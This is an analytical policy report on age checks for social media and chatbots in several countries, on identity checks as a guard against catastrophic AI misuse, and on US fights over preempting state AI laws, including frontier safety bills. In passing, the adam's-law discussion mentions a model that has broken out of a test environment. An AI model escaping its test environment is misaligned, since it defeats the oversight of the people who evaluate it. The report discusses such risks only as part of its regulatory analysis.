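These measures cover the companies that build frontier models, but only as providers of products to children. According to *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026), the Senate package would require companies including OpenAI and Anthropic to provide privacy safeguards and family accounts. None of the bills regulates how companies train models, test them for dangerous capabilities or use them internally.

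Of these measures, Adam's Law comes closest to frontier safety regulation. If OpenAI put a much more capable model into ChatGPT, the update would probably count as a substantial modification, and OpenAI would have to assess it before release and undergo independent audits. Frontier safety laws use similar tools, but the assessment under Adam's Law covers only harm to a child from the child's own use of the chatbot. A model could pass even if it could help an adult make a pathogen or had broken out of a test environment. A model used only inside the company would need no assessment. Companies and auditors might still gain experience that is useful for frontier models, though auditors who can detect flattery may not be good at testing for biological weapons risks.

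Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that in September Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. KOSA's sponsors have also fought for a duty of care, but it is a very old idea in injury law, and the negotiators could have adopted it without KOSA.

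## Age limits and age checks, from social media to chatbots

Rules that protect children online work only if a company knows which of its users are children. COPPA and California's first chatbot law mostly let companies avoid finding out. Newer measures, such as Adam's Law in California and the Senate's GUARD Act, push them to check users' ages. Governments first required age checks on pornography sites and social media, and those results are the best available guide to what age limits on chatbots would do.

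### How a company can check ages

Age verification proves a user's age, usually with an official document. Age assurance is a broader term that also covers estimates. In a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence and takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces. The method is accurate, but it shuts out people who have no document and leaves the company, or a contractor, handling copies of other users' documents.

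Facial age estimation needs only a selfie. The software, trained on photographs of people of known age, guesses how old the user is. It does not need to identify anyone, and the company can delete the picture straight away.

Behavioural inference estimates a user's age from data the company already has, such as how old the account is, when its owner is active and what they write about. OpenAI began using such a system for ChatGPT in January 2026. Accounts classified as belonging to under-18s get a more restricted version, and adults who are misclassified can send a selfie or a document to get the full version back.

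Apple and Google can also check a user's age once, in the app store or operating system, and pass an age range to every app. Far fewer companies then see the documents used to prove age. But an app store can't identify which family member is using a tablet, and its age check doesn't apply when a child opens a chatbot in a web browser.

Steve Wood studied 70 platforms, including AI services and games, and found that 46 used at least one kind of age assurance, according to Posos Devrani's *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* (2026). Facial estimation was the most common method, followed by matching a photo to an identity document and by credit card checks.

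### How often an estimator gets it wrong

NIST, the US standards agency, tests facial age estimators that companies submit. In its 2024 evaluation, the average error on a large set of visa photographs was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in 2014, and errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. Estimators do better on teenagers, whose faces change quickly. Yoti, a British company that supplies many platforms, has reported an average error of about 1.3 years for ages 13 to 17. In a 2025 trial for the Australian government, estimates for school students fell within 18 months of the true age 85% of the time.

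Averages like these don't show how well an estimator works near the age limit. Suppose a chatbot company must keep out under-18s, and its age estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true age with a standard deviation of two years (an average error of about 1.6 years). The share of people of true age *a* who pass a cut-off *c* is Φ((*a* − *c*)/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The typical 17-year-old is 17.5, so about 40% of them pass a cut-off of 18 (Φ(−0.25)). The table shows the number of wrong results if 1,000 people of each age take the test, first with a cut-off of 18 and then with a cut-off of 21 as a safety margin.

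| True age | Wrong results, cut-off at 18 | Wrong results, cut-off at 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 106 let in | 3 let in |
| 16 | 227 let in | 12 let in |
| 17 | 401 let in | 40 let in |
| 18 | 401 refused | 894 refused |
| 19 | 227 refused | 773 refused |
| 20 | 106 refused | 599 refused |

A cut-off of 18 lets in about a quarter of these minors and refuses about a quarter of these young adults. The margin reduces the number of minors who get in from 734 to 55, but it also refuses half of all adults aged 18 to 23. Even if better software reduced the standard deviation to one year, a cut-off of 18 would still let in 309 of the 17-year-olds.

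Age estimation is therefore good at approving people in their thirties and blocking 12-year-olds. A strict company has to ask anyone near the limit for other proof, usually a document. A limit of 16 makes this harder, because many 16-year-olds have no driving licence or passport.

### Australia

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts and can face fines of up to A$49.5 million if they don't. Children and parents face no penalty.

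Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports on a *British Medical Journal* study that followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 from before the ban until three months after it began. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, many through their own accounts. About two-thirds of the participants had encountered an age check. The most common checks asked users to provide a photo or simply to declare their age, and a declaration does very little to verify age.

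Daily use held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16, whom the ban does not cover. If use normally rises with age, the ban may have slowed that rise a little for younger teenagers, but the sample is too small and the period too short to be confident of that.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, found much the same in its study of children aged 10 to 15. More than 8 in 10 teenagers were still on social media three months into the ban, and eSafety blamed the companies for failing to introduce effective checks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026). Most of the children were using it as often in March as before the ban. Parents had also become less aware of what their children were doing. This is worrying because a 14-year-old who signs up as an adult also loses the protections platforms give teenagers' accounts.

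The government responded by comparing the ban to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*. The comparison is partly fair, because a drinking age sets a norm and gives parents some backing even though teenagers still drink in every country that has one. But sellers check ages at the counter, and a drinking age that more than 8 in 10 teenagers ignored would not be working well.

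The early results also provide little evidence about whether teenagers would be happier if they all left social media together, because most teenagers in Australia have not left.

The ban applies to services on which users interact with one another, so it leaves out standalone chatbots. Australia regulates those through separate industry codes, which eSafety registers and enforces under the country's main online safety law. Since March 2026, the codes have required companion chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm material to first check that a user is an adult.

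### Britain

Britain began by restricting the content children can see online. The Online Safety Act of 2023 makes platforms assess and reduce risks to children, and since July 2025 services that allow pornography or material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders have had to use effective age checks to keep children away from it. In a survey by the charity Internet Matters, which Posos Devrani cites, almost half of children thought the checks were easy to bypass, about a third said they had done so, and more than a quarter of parents had let their child bypass one.

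The government went further in June 2026 and announced a ban on social media for under-16s. According to the UK government's *Fact sheet* (2026), ministers intend to use the Australian model, which covers Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Facebook and X, and to leave out messaging services such as WhatsApp. The government laid the first regulations in Parliament on 8 December 2026, and services will have to keep under-16s out from 26 May 2027, according to the UK government's *Childhood first* (2026). Ministers have promised further regulations by May to restrict livestreaming and contact with strangers for under-16s on other services, including games. For 16- and 17-year-olds those features will be off by default.

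Many British adults would not need a new age check, because a platform could rely on an account open for more than 16 years, a linked credit card or an email address whose owner's age has already been verified. The platform would learn a little more about them in the process. Ofcom, the regulator, has not yet said which methods are good enough to show that someone is over 16.

Some chatbots may fall outside Britain's Online Safety Act, which regulates search engines and services where users share content with each other. Lorna Woods, a law professor whose analysis Posos Devrani cites, argues that some standalone chatbots are neither. A companion chatbot that talks only to its user could therefore fall outside the Act, although a hobbyists' forum is covered. In February 2026 the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. Those duties would apply to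 a chatbot that produced child abuse images, but not to much of what worries parents about companion chatbots, which is legal.

The June plans went beyond illegal content. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* that the government's restrictions would extend to chatbots as well as social media. The ban itself applies only to platforms where users see content from other users, so any limits on standalone chatbots will need separate rules.

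### The European Union

The EU already had a general rule, Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms that minors can use to provide "a high level of privacy, safety, and security". Because the wording was vague, the European Commission published more than 60 pages of non-binding guidelines on it in July 2025, as Galissaire (2026) points out in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*.

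Several member states had meanwhile proposed bans of their own, and the Commission did not want a different age limit in every country. On 17 September 2026 it proposed a single regulation, the EU KIDS Act, which has nothing to do with the American bill of the same name. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, sets out the age limits:

- Children aged 3 to 12 could use only child-friendly video services, for an hour a day, through an account that a parent controls.
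- At 13 and 14 they could have a "mini account" with a limited number of contacts, which a parent manages, again for an hour a day.
- From 15 they could open their own accounts.

Under the EU KIDS Act, all under-18s would get services without infinite scroll, night-time notifications or messages from strangers. Companies would have to prove that their services are safe, rather than regulators having to prove that they are not. Large platforms would have to submit new products to an independent auditor, and fines could reach 6% of worldwide revenue, according to LaCasse in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*.

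The proposal covers chatbots, but the age limit of 15 doesn't appear to apply to them. Two days before the launch, Scott (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen Moves to Lock Down Social Media for Under-15s* that a leaked draft suggested it would. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* describes a limit on opening accounts on "certain online social networking services and video-sharing platforms". Other parts of the text cover chatbots, and Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, considers those parts more important than the age limit that drew everyone's attention. He counts more than 40 articles, including a long list of design duties for games, app stores and chatbots, and detailed rules for establishing a user's age.

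AI companions would be off by default for minors. If minors can use one, its provider would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The same duty would apply to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a company could test for a harm that may develop only over months, and nobody has a good answer yet. An age check gives an immediate result, which may be why legislators turn to it first.

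Before this, EU law dealt with AI companions mainly through the AI Act, which bans some manipulative practices but does not treat a system as high-risk just because children are likely to use it. The European Parliament wanted to go further than the Commission has. In 2025 it called for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with parental consent allowed from 13 (*Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). Parliament and the member states must both approve the KIDS Act, and Scott expects it to take effect in 2028 at the earliest.

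Age limits can fail in court in Europe too. France's Constitutional Council struck down a national ban for under-15s, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling. The Council held that the ban restricted free expression disproportionately and that the legislature had not provided enough privacy safeguards for the age checks the ban would have required of everyone.

### The United States

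The leading American case on age checks is about pornography. A Texas law requires a website to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of its material is sexual and harmful to minors. An adult-industry trade group challenged the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* in June 2025.

The result depended on how strictly the Court reviewed the law. When a law restricts speech because of its content, judges usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to use the least restrictive means available, and few laws survive it. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, applied a milder test called intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that states may keep this material from minors, that this power includes requiring proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, said that the law directly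 burdened speech that adults have a right to see, so Texas should have had to show that no less restrictive method would work as well.

Minors have no right to see the material in that case, but they do have a right to most of what is on Instagram, so the ruling gives much weaker support to age checks for social media. Trial judges have kept blocking laws that require those checks, often because of how the laws define the sites they cover, as Roll Call's *Kids online safety push faces First Amendment hurdles* (2026) explains. Courts struck down laws in Arkansas, Georgia, Louisiana, Nebraska and Virginia partly because each exempted some kinds of site, such as news, shopping or games. The judge in the Georgia case observed that officials would have to look at a site's content to know whether the law applied, which brings back strict scrutiny.

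Legislators who exempt newspapers and shops from age checks make the law look like a judgement about speech, but if they exempt nobody, people must prove their age to read the news.

Some laws are nevertheless in force, including Florida's and a Texas law that requires app stores to check ages. The Supreme Court declined to block the Texas law.

American chatbot laws cover chatbots explicitly, so they don't depend on stretching a definition of social media. That may also make them easier to defend. The exemptions in California's first chatbot law depend on the software's purpose and have little to do with the opinions it expresses. A law that required proof of age only for sexual role-play would be close to the Texas case. The GUARD Act's check for every user of every chatbot is much less like that case, because adults would have to prove their age even to get help with their tax returns.

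Some companies have set age limits without waiting for the courts. In November 2025, while families were suing it, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters and introduced age checks to enforce the rule.

### Workarounds and less careful services

In the Australian study of 408 adolescents, between 15% and 19% reported using a fake account, and between 9% and 29% had used someone else's. Up to 11% had used a private browsing mode. These methods are simple, and better facial estimation would not stop a child from using an older brother's account.

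Virtual private networks (VPNs) let users get around one country's age checks by appearing to be in another. When Britain's checks began in July 2025, the provider Proton VPN reported a rise of more than 1,400% in British sign-ups. Many of those customers were surely adults who did not want to give a pornography site a face scan.

The more serious worry is that checks send people to services that ignore the law. The best evidence comes from American states that required age checks for pornography. David Lang and colleagues compared Google searches in those states with searches elsewhere. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a large rival that did not comply rose by 48% and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. The data can't separate teenagers from adults or show whether people visited the sites they searched for.

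*How will bans on social media affect children?* (Turner Lee, Stewart and Oxenstierna, 2025) cites a study that similarly found that restrictions on social media push children towards television, games or "darker corners of the internet" more than towards time offline.

Displacement could be worse for chatbots than for social media. A teenager who leaves Instagram for an obscure app loses their friends, which is a strong reason to stay, but one who leaves a companion chatbot can build a new companion elsewhere in minutes. The large companies now have crisis protocols and lawyers who worry about suits like the Raine family's, while a small developer abroad may have neither. An age check that stops casual use by 11-year-olds could still be worth having even if determined 16-year-olds get round it.

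### Privacy, free speech and the reply

To identify children, a company has to check the ages of its adult users too. Schmon (2026), in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy*, argues for the Electronic Frontier Foundation that the European proposal would put online services behind age gates and undermine every user's privacy. CCIA Europe, which lobbies for technology companies, warned that a store of identity documents linking children to their parents would attract criminals. It has an interest in saying so, but the danger is real. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor, some of whom had sent the photos to appeal a decision about their age.

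The free speech objection is that age checks deter people from viewing lawful material, even if nobody steals their data. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which defends speech online, told Roll Call that age verification places a "gigantic burden" on access to protected speech. Turner Lee and colleagues add that people without official documents would lose access, and that LGBTQ+ teenagers often find support online that they do not have at home.

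Both objections are stronger for chatbots. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and a company that has checked a user's passport could link those conversations to a name. Estimating age from behaviour avoids the passport check but requires software to analyse the conversations for signs of the user's age.

Defenders of age checks reply that a check can prove someone's age without revealing anything else. The EU is building an open-source app that works this way, due by the end of 2026. The user proves their age once, and the app then tells each website only that the user is over the limit. The European Commission has also set criteria for proof-of-age services and plans to list those that meet its privacy and security standards. If the app works as designed, it would address most of the concern about stolen documents.

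This would still leave some problems. Users must trust whoever issues the proof, and people without a document still need another way in. Also, the less a proof reveals about its owner, the harder it is to notice that an 18-year-old has lent it to a 14-year-old. Agustín Reyna, who heads the European Consumer Organisation, wants better protection for children but told The New York Times that age verification was "not a silver bullet".

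Turner Lee and colleagues would rather regulate the design of platforms, which would protect adults too. A company can turn off infinite scroll for everyone without asking anyone's age. Adam's Law gives chatbot companies a similar option, but few will take it because adults would then face a two-hour daily limit. Companies accept age checks partly so that they can keep the profitable features for everyone else.

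### Could identity checks help prevent catastrophic misuse?

Age checks on chatbots do almost nothing directly to reduce catastrophic risk, because they do not change what a model can do and an adult who wanted to misuse a frontier model would pass them.

Identity checks are more relevant here, and some AI companies already use them. Since 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using some of its advanced models through its programming interface. In 2026 it began giving security professionals who verify their identity fuller help with cyber tasks that it restricts for the public. Companies that make DNA to order have done something similar for longer. Many screen both the sequence and the customer, so they treat a request for part of a dangerous virus differently depending on whether it comes from a university laboratory or a private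 address.

Identity checks have three real uses here:

- A banned user can't simply open another account.
- Investigators can trace an attack to a person, which may deter some people from trying.
- Developers can refuse dangerous requests from the public and still help a vaccine researcher, so safeguards cost less and companies are more willing to keep them strict.

Identity checks meant to prevent dangerous uses of AI can tolerate fewer errors than age checks on social media. A ban that kept 95% of under-16s off social media would be a great success, since harm to children falls roughly in line with the number exposed. But if 200 people tried to use a frontier model to make a pandemic virus and identity checks stopped 95% of them, ten would get through, and one could be enough. Someone with serious intentions can also get around the checks easily by stealing an account or recruiting an accomplice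 with a clean record. Identity documents show a person's name and date of birth but not their intentions. For this purpose, identity checks are useful only together with safeguards in the model and monitoring of what people ask it.

The technology also carries over less neatly than it may seem. Facial estimation is useless for screening out bioterrorists, who look like any other adults. The privacy-preserving proofs that the EU is developing are the best form of age check because they hide the user's identity, but an investigator would need to know it. A government with an excellent age-check system would still have to build a separate one for dangerous capabilities, though it could reuse some of the companies that check documents and some of the rules on how long they may keep them.

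The legal support is also thin. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* rests on the state's power to keep certain material from minors, which does not support requiring adults to give their names before a chatbot answers a chemistry question. American courts have often protected anonymous speech. Companies can impose checks themselves, since the First Amendment restrains only the government. A legal requirement limited to a few dangerous capabilities would be far easier to defend than one covering every conversation.

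Joining the two is politically risky. Voters who had to show a passport to ask a chatbot for a recipe may be less willing to accept checks where they matter most. Checks on a small number of powerful tools would affect few people and could be far stricter, much as pharmacists keep records for some medicines but sell most others to anyone.

Neither kind of check works on a model whose weights, the numbers that make it run, are free to download, because anyone with the file can run it without an account on their own or rented computers. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, which would cover some of the rented machines. But if a model is small enough to run on a laptop, people can use it without going through a company that could check their name or age.

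## Child safety in the fight over blocking state AI laws

Most American rules on chatbots and frontier models are state laws. Congress can preempt them, either by passing a federal law that conflicts with them or by barring states from regulating the subject at all. Since May 2025, the White House and Republican leaders in Congress have tried several times to preempt state AI laws, but none of these attempts had become a statute by December 2026. Concerns about child safety helped defeat the first attempt. In later attempts, supporters of preemption offered federal child safety laws in return or promised to leave the states' own child safety laws alone.

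### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium to the Republicans' budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The moratorium exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy and laws that apply to everyone, such as an ordinary fraud statute. It had no exemption for child safety and no federal rules to replace the state ones.

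The House passed the budget bill by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted against it.

A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but its provisions have to concern spending or taxes. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium so that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get a share of new federal broadband grants. Republicans held 53 seats and could expect no Democratic votes for the moratorium, so four Republican defectors could remove it.

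Opponents' joint letters to Congress are a good record of their motives. In mid-May, 40 attorneys general from both parties defended state laws on AI-generated explicit images, election deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and spam calls. More than 100 organisations, including unions, civil rights groups and university research centres, signed a letter organised by Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group. They argued that blocking state laws would let a company deliberately design a harmful algorithm without being held accountable. In early June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states objected to losing the power to respond to new technology. At the end of the month, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, made a similar argument about states' rights.

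Child safety was one of many examples in these letters, and federalism and consumer protection were at least as prominent. But some of the people behind them had already been involved in the fight over social media. One of the two organisers of the legislators' letter was Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican whose 17-year-old son killed himself in 2022 after a scammer blackmailed him on Instagram. Sanders had sent copies of Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* to her fellow governors.

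### Blackburn's deal and the 99–1 vote

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the Republican sponsor of KOSA, had reason to dislike the moratorium because it threatened state laws on children and a 2024 Tennessee law that protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version. States could keep laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and people's names, voices and likenesses, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

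That condition could have made the exception useless. Any company facing a state chatbot law could have argued in court that its burden was disproportionate, and the state would have risked its broadband money while the case went on. Child safety groups and Democrats attacked the wording at once. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day, saying the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She added that Congress should pass laws like KOSA before it blocked state laws. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to strike the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it.

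*Don't Let Big Tech Hold America's Kids Hostage* (Toscano and Hayden, 2025) gave child safety advocates much of the credit for the moratorium's defeat. Toscano and Hayden both work at the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigned against the moratorium, so they had an interest in making that claim. The margin of the vote is poor evidence for it, because the moratorium had already lost by then and even Cruz voted to strike it.

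The negotiations in the two days before the vote are better evidence of how much child safety mattered. Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson had already come out against the moratorium, so Cruz could lose few other Republicans, and he made concessions to Blackburn on children and artists. The five-year version probably would not have been defeated without the child safety issue, since Blackburn might have kept supporting it if the exception had been better drafted. But child safety alone was not enough, because she also cared about Nashville's musicians and several of her colleagues cared mainly about states' rights.

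Blackburn's statement did not mention catastrophic risk, but frontier safety laws were among the main beneficiaries. California's SB 53 became law three months later. The five-year version of the moratorium would have blocked it, because it protects the general public and fits none of the exceptions Blackburn had won.

### The defence bill

In November 2025 House leaders looked for a way to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Trump urged Congress to set a federal AI standard either there or in a separate bill. In the same weeks the Energy and Commerce Committee announced a hearing on 19 children's bills, after years of delay.

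Toscano and Hayden suspected that the children's bills were connected to preemption, citing a Politico Pro report that insiders on Capitol Hill widely saw the bills as a way to get child safety advocates to stop opposing it. They wanted Congress to consider preemption, the defence bill and the children's bills separately. They also accepted that "narrow preemption" of state AI laws might be appropriate in a separate bill, which suggests that their support for state laws outside child safety had limits.

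Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to Congress against the plan, this time citing chatbots' harmful conversations with children as well as scams and deepfakes. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill was not the right place for preemption, and the final text did not include it.

But the House's children's bills had their own preemption clauses. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE, 2025) counted 11 such bills the day before a subcommittee voted on them, and its executive Haley McNamara compared the clauses to "giving Big Tech an undeserved gift". Tech Policy Press reported that Frank Pallone, the panel's senior Democrat, said the bills "put a ceiling on kids' privacy and safety". KOSA and the COPPA update advanced on party-line votes.

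The Family Online Safety Institute's *The Inconsistent State of U.S. Tech Policy* (2026) distinguishes between narrow and broad preemption clauses. A narrow clause overrides only state laws that conflict with the federal one, so a state can add stricter duties if companies can obey both. Several children's bills would instead have overridden any state law that "relates to" the same subject, which could remove a stricter law even if it was compatible with the federal one. A federal child safety law could therefore have overridden a state chatbot law without anyone mentioning AI preemption. Pallone had most of this language removed before the House passed the KIDS Act in June 2026.

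### The executive order and its child safety exception

On 11 December 2025, the day the subcommittee voted, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits, money and pressure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), its main provisions required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and they cut off part of a federal broadband fund to any state whose AI laws count as "onerous".

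The order told two presidential advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws but leave state child safety laws alone. This exception applied only to the proposed law, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law, and the government could still withhold broadband money because of one. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the administration would not push back on child safety laws, but the order itself did not limit enforcement in that way. A few weeks later the White House lobbied against a Utah bill that combined protections for children with rules on frontier models.

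The order has had some effect without a court ruling. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems, and both xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one based on notifying people. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were only part of the cause, since Colorado's governor and many businesses had wanted to soften the law from the start.

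In July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement. Under its reasoning, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal in late November.

### The March framework and the June offer

In recommendations published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would stop states from regulating AI development but let them enforce general laws that protect children. EPIC called the plan light on protection. The plan included no legislative text, so Congress could not pass it as it stood.

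In June the White House offered a trade, according to an Axios report relayed in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). States would lose the power to regulate AI for three years, and in return Congress would pass KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification requirements. The NO FAKES Act would give people legal control over AI copies of their voice and likeness. Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, led the negotiations. The offer included what she had asked for a year earlier, when she said Congress should pass KOSA before it blocked state laws.

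According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, White House officials met conservative advocacy groups including the American Principles Project and NCOSE, which had condemned preemption six months before. They also met the anti-abuse organisation RAINN and, separately, companies that reportedly included Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. Blackburn's office promised that the deal would not override every state law on AI or child safety, but no agreed text showed which laws would survive.

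The trade had to pass both chambers, but they disagreed about its main component, KOSA, which includes a duty of care only in the Senate version. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, warned that many senators worried about trampling on states' rights. Chuck Schumer, his Democratic counterpart, saw little time for it in the calendar, and Zweifel-Keegan suspected that Schumer preferred to wait until after an election that Democrats expected to strengthen their position.

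The House passed the KIDS Act later in June, and a Senate committee approved KOSA in August. Neither bill was tied to a freeze on state AI laws, so child safety groups had less reason to accept one. By late November, Congress had enacted neither the child safety bills nor the freeze.

The Senate's new defence bill includes Hawley and Durbin's bill on child sexual exploitation. Mollenkamp's account of the plan mentions no concession on state AI laws, so senators can still attach a child safety measure to a larger bill without agreeing to preempt those laws.

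### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner on preemption. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 4 June 2026 they released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. It would replace state rules on frontier models with federal rules on the same subject, whereas the White House was offering laws on a different subject.

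The draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Large developers would have had to publish plans for catastrophic risk, report safety incidents and hire licensed outside organisations to assess them. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft did not distinguish federalising a state law from preempting it.

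In July, the sponsors introduced a much shorter revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a narrower preemption clause, under which states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The clause is openly aimed at the three state frontier safety laws. It expressly preserves state laws protecting minors, along with general laws, rules on how businesses and individuals use AI, and states' own procurement rules.

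The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). As of mid-September, none of the 11 bills in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) had reached the House floor. The Senate negotiators' separate draft, which would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws, had not become law by late November. Like the children's bills, all of these will expire with this Congress.

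### What each side would gain and lose

The central clause of the June offer, the three-year freeze, would benefit AI companies, though how much would depend on the exceptions. Frontier safety advocates could lose SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, along with any stronger laws that states might pass before mid-2029. None of the three measures offered in exchange deals with catastrophic risk, so the announced terms would not make up for that loss.

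KOSA would create the duty of care that child safety groups have sought since 2022. It would also be permanent, while the freeze on state AI laws would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it. These terms make the trade look attractive to them. But KOSA was written for social media and would probably not cover a chatbot that talks only to its user. Parents would get a stronger law for Instagram but would lose the state laws that deal with Character.AI if the exceptions to the freeze were weak.

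The burden on companies would also be uneven. Meta would gain from the freeze but would have to redesign its platforms under the duty of care. A developer with no social network, such as Anthropic, would gain from the freeze and bear hardly any of that burden. Age verification could fall on social platforms, chatbots or app stores, depending on the wording, so the companies at the White House did not all want the same clause. Musicians and actors would gain from the NO FAKES Act, and AI companies would get one national rule on likenesses instead of several state ones. Free speech groups objected to the package, which would make adults prove their age and give those groups nothing they wanted.

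Frontier safety advocates had much more to gain from the Obernolte–Trahan bill. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a lawyer who studies national security risks from AI, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed. He valued its rule-making power most. The draft would have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for safety plans and license auditors, and it authorised $100 million a year for the department's AI centre, which now gets about $15 million. He still judged the draft worse than no bill, because its preemption clause went so far beyond the rules it would replace.

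Bullock's main concern was that courts might read "specifically regulating" more broadly than it sounds, because they often look at what a law does rather than how its drafters describe it. California once banned the sale of meat from animals too sick to walk, to stop slaughterhouses from processing them. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court held that the sales ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses that federal law barred states from giving. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots could count as a rule on development if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock was almost certain that the draft would have overridden a Texas law that includes a ban on developing AI systems that impersonate children in sexual conversations. He thought Idaho's law on conversational AI might be overridden too.

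Child safety groups would therefore have lost some state laws under the draft, which offered no child safety provisions in return. Bullock considered this both a legal and a political mistake. The July bill corrects it by explicitly protecting state laws on minors, although child safety groups still gain nothing directly from the bill.

The July bill is a mixed result for frontier safety advocates. These changes help them:

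- Preemption covers three kinds of rule instead of all regulation of AI development.
- The commerce secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for defying an order.

Other changes make the bill worse for them. The preemption of state laws no longer expires after three years. Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need continuous outside assessment. The June version set the threshold at $500 million in revenue. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safety rules, also found no channel for whistleblowers in the new text.

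ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the bill would preempt state laws the day it took effect, while the market of licensed auditors would take years to build. In the meantime, developers would face fewer checks than they do now or could soon expect from the states. Delaying preemption until the federal system works would easily fix this, and a sponsor who refused would have trouble justifying it.

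ARI also objects to the bill's standard for acceptable risk reduction, which is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer judges this first, and a company that expects large profits from a release will be inclined to see large benefits. Outside assessors would review that judgement, and the commerce secretary could intervene if danger were imminent, but the developer would not need anyone's permission before a release.

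Industry would gain one set of rules and an end to new state duties in those three areas. In return, it would face annual audits, fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and possible emergency orders. The largest companies can easily afford the audits and fines. They may be more concerned about the emergency power, which has no equivalent in the state laws. But the Trump administration had already used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw a model, and companies could prefer a written procedure with deadlines and a right to judicial review.

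### Why the exception protects chatbot laws and not frontier safety laws

Drafters can make an exception for child safety by exempting laws based on their subject, as the December order did, or on the stage at which they apply, as the June draft did when it left states free to regulate AI products after release. A companion chatbot law usually qualifies under either approach because it protects minors and governs how a finished product behaves with a user.

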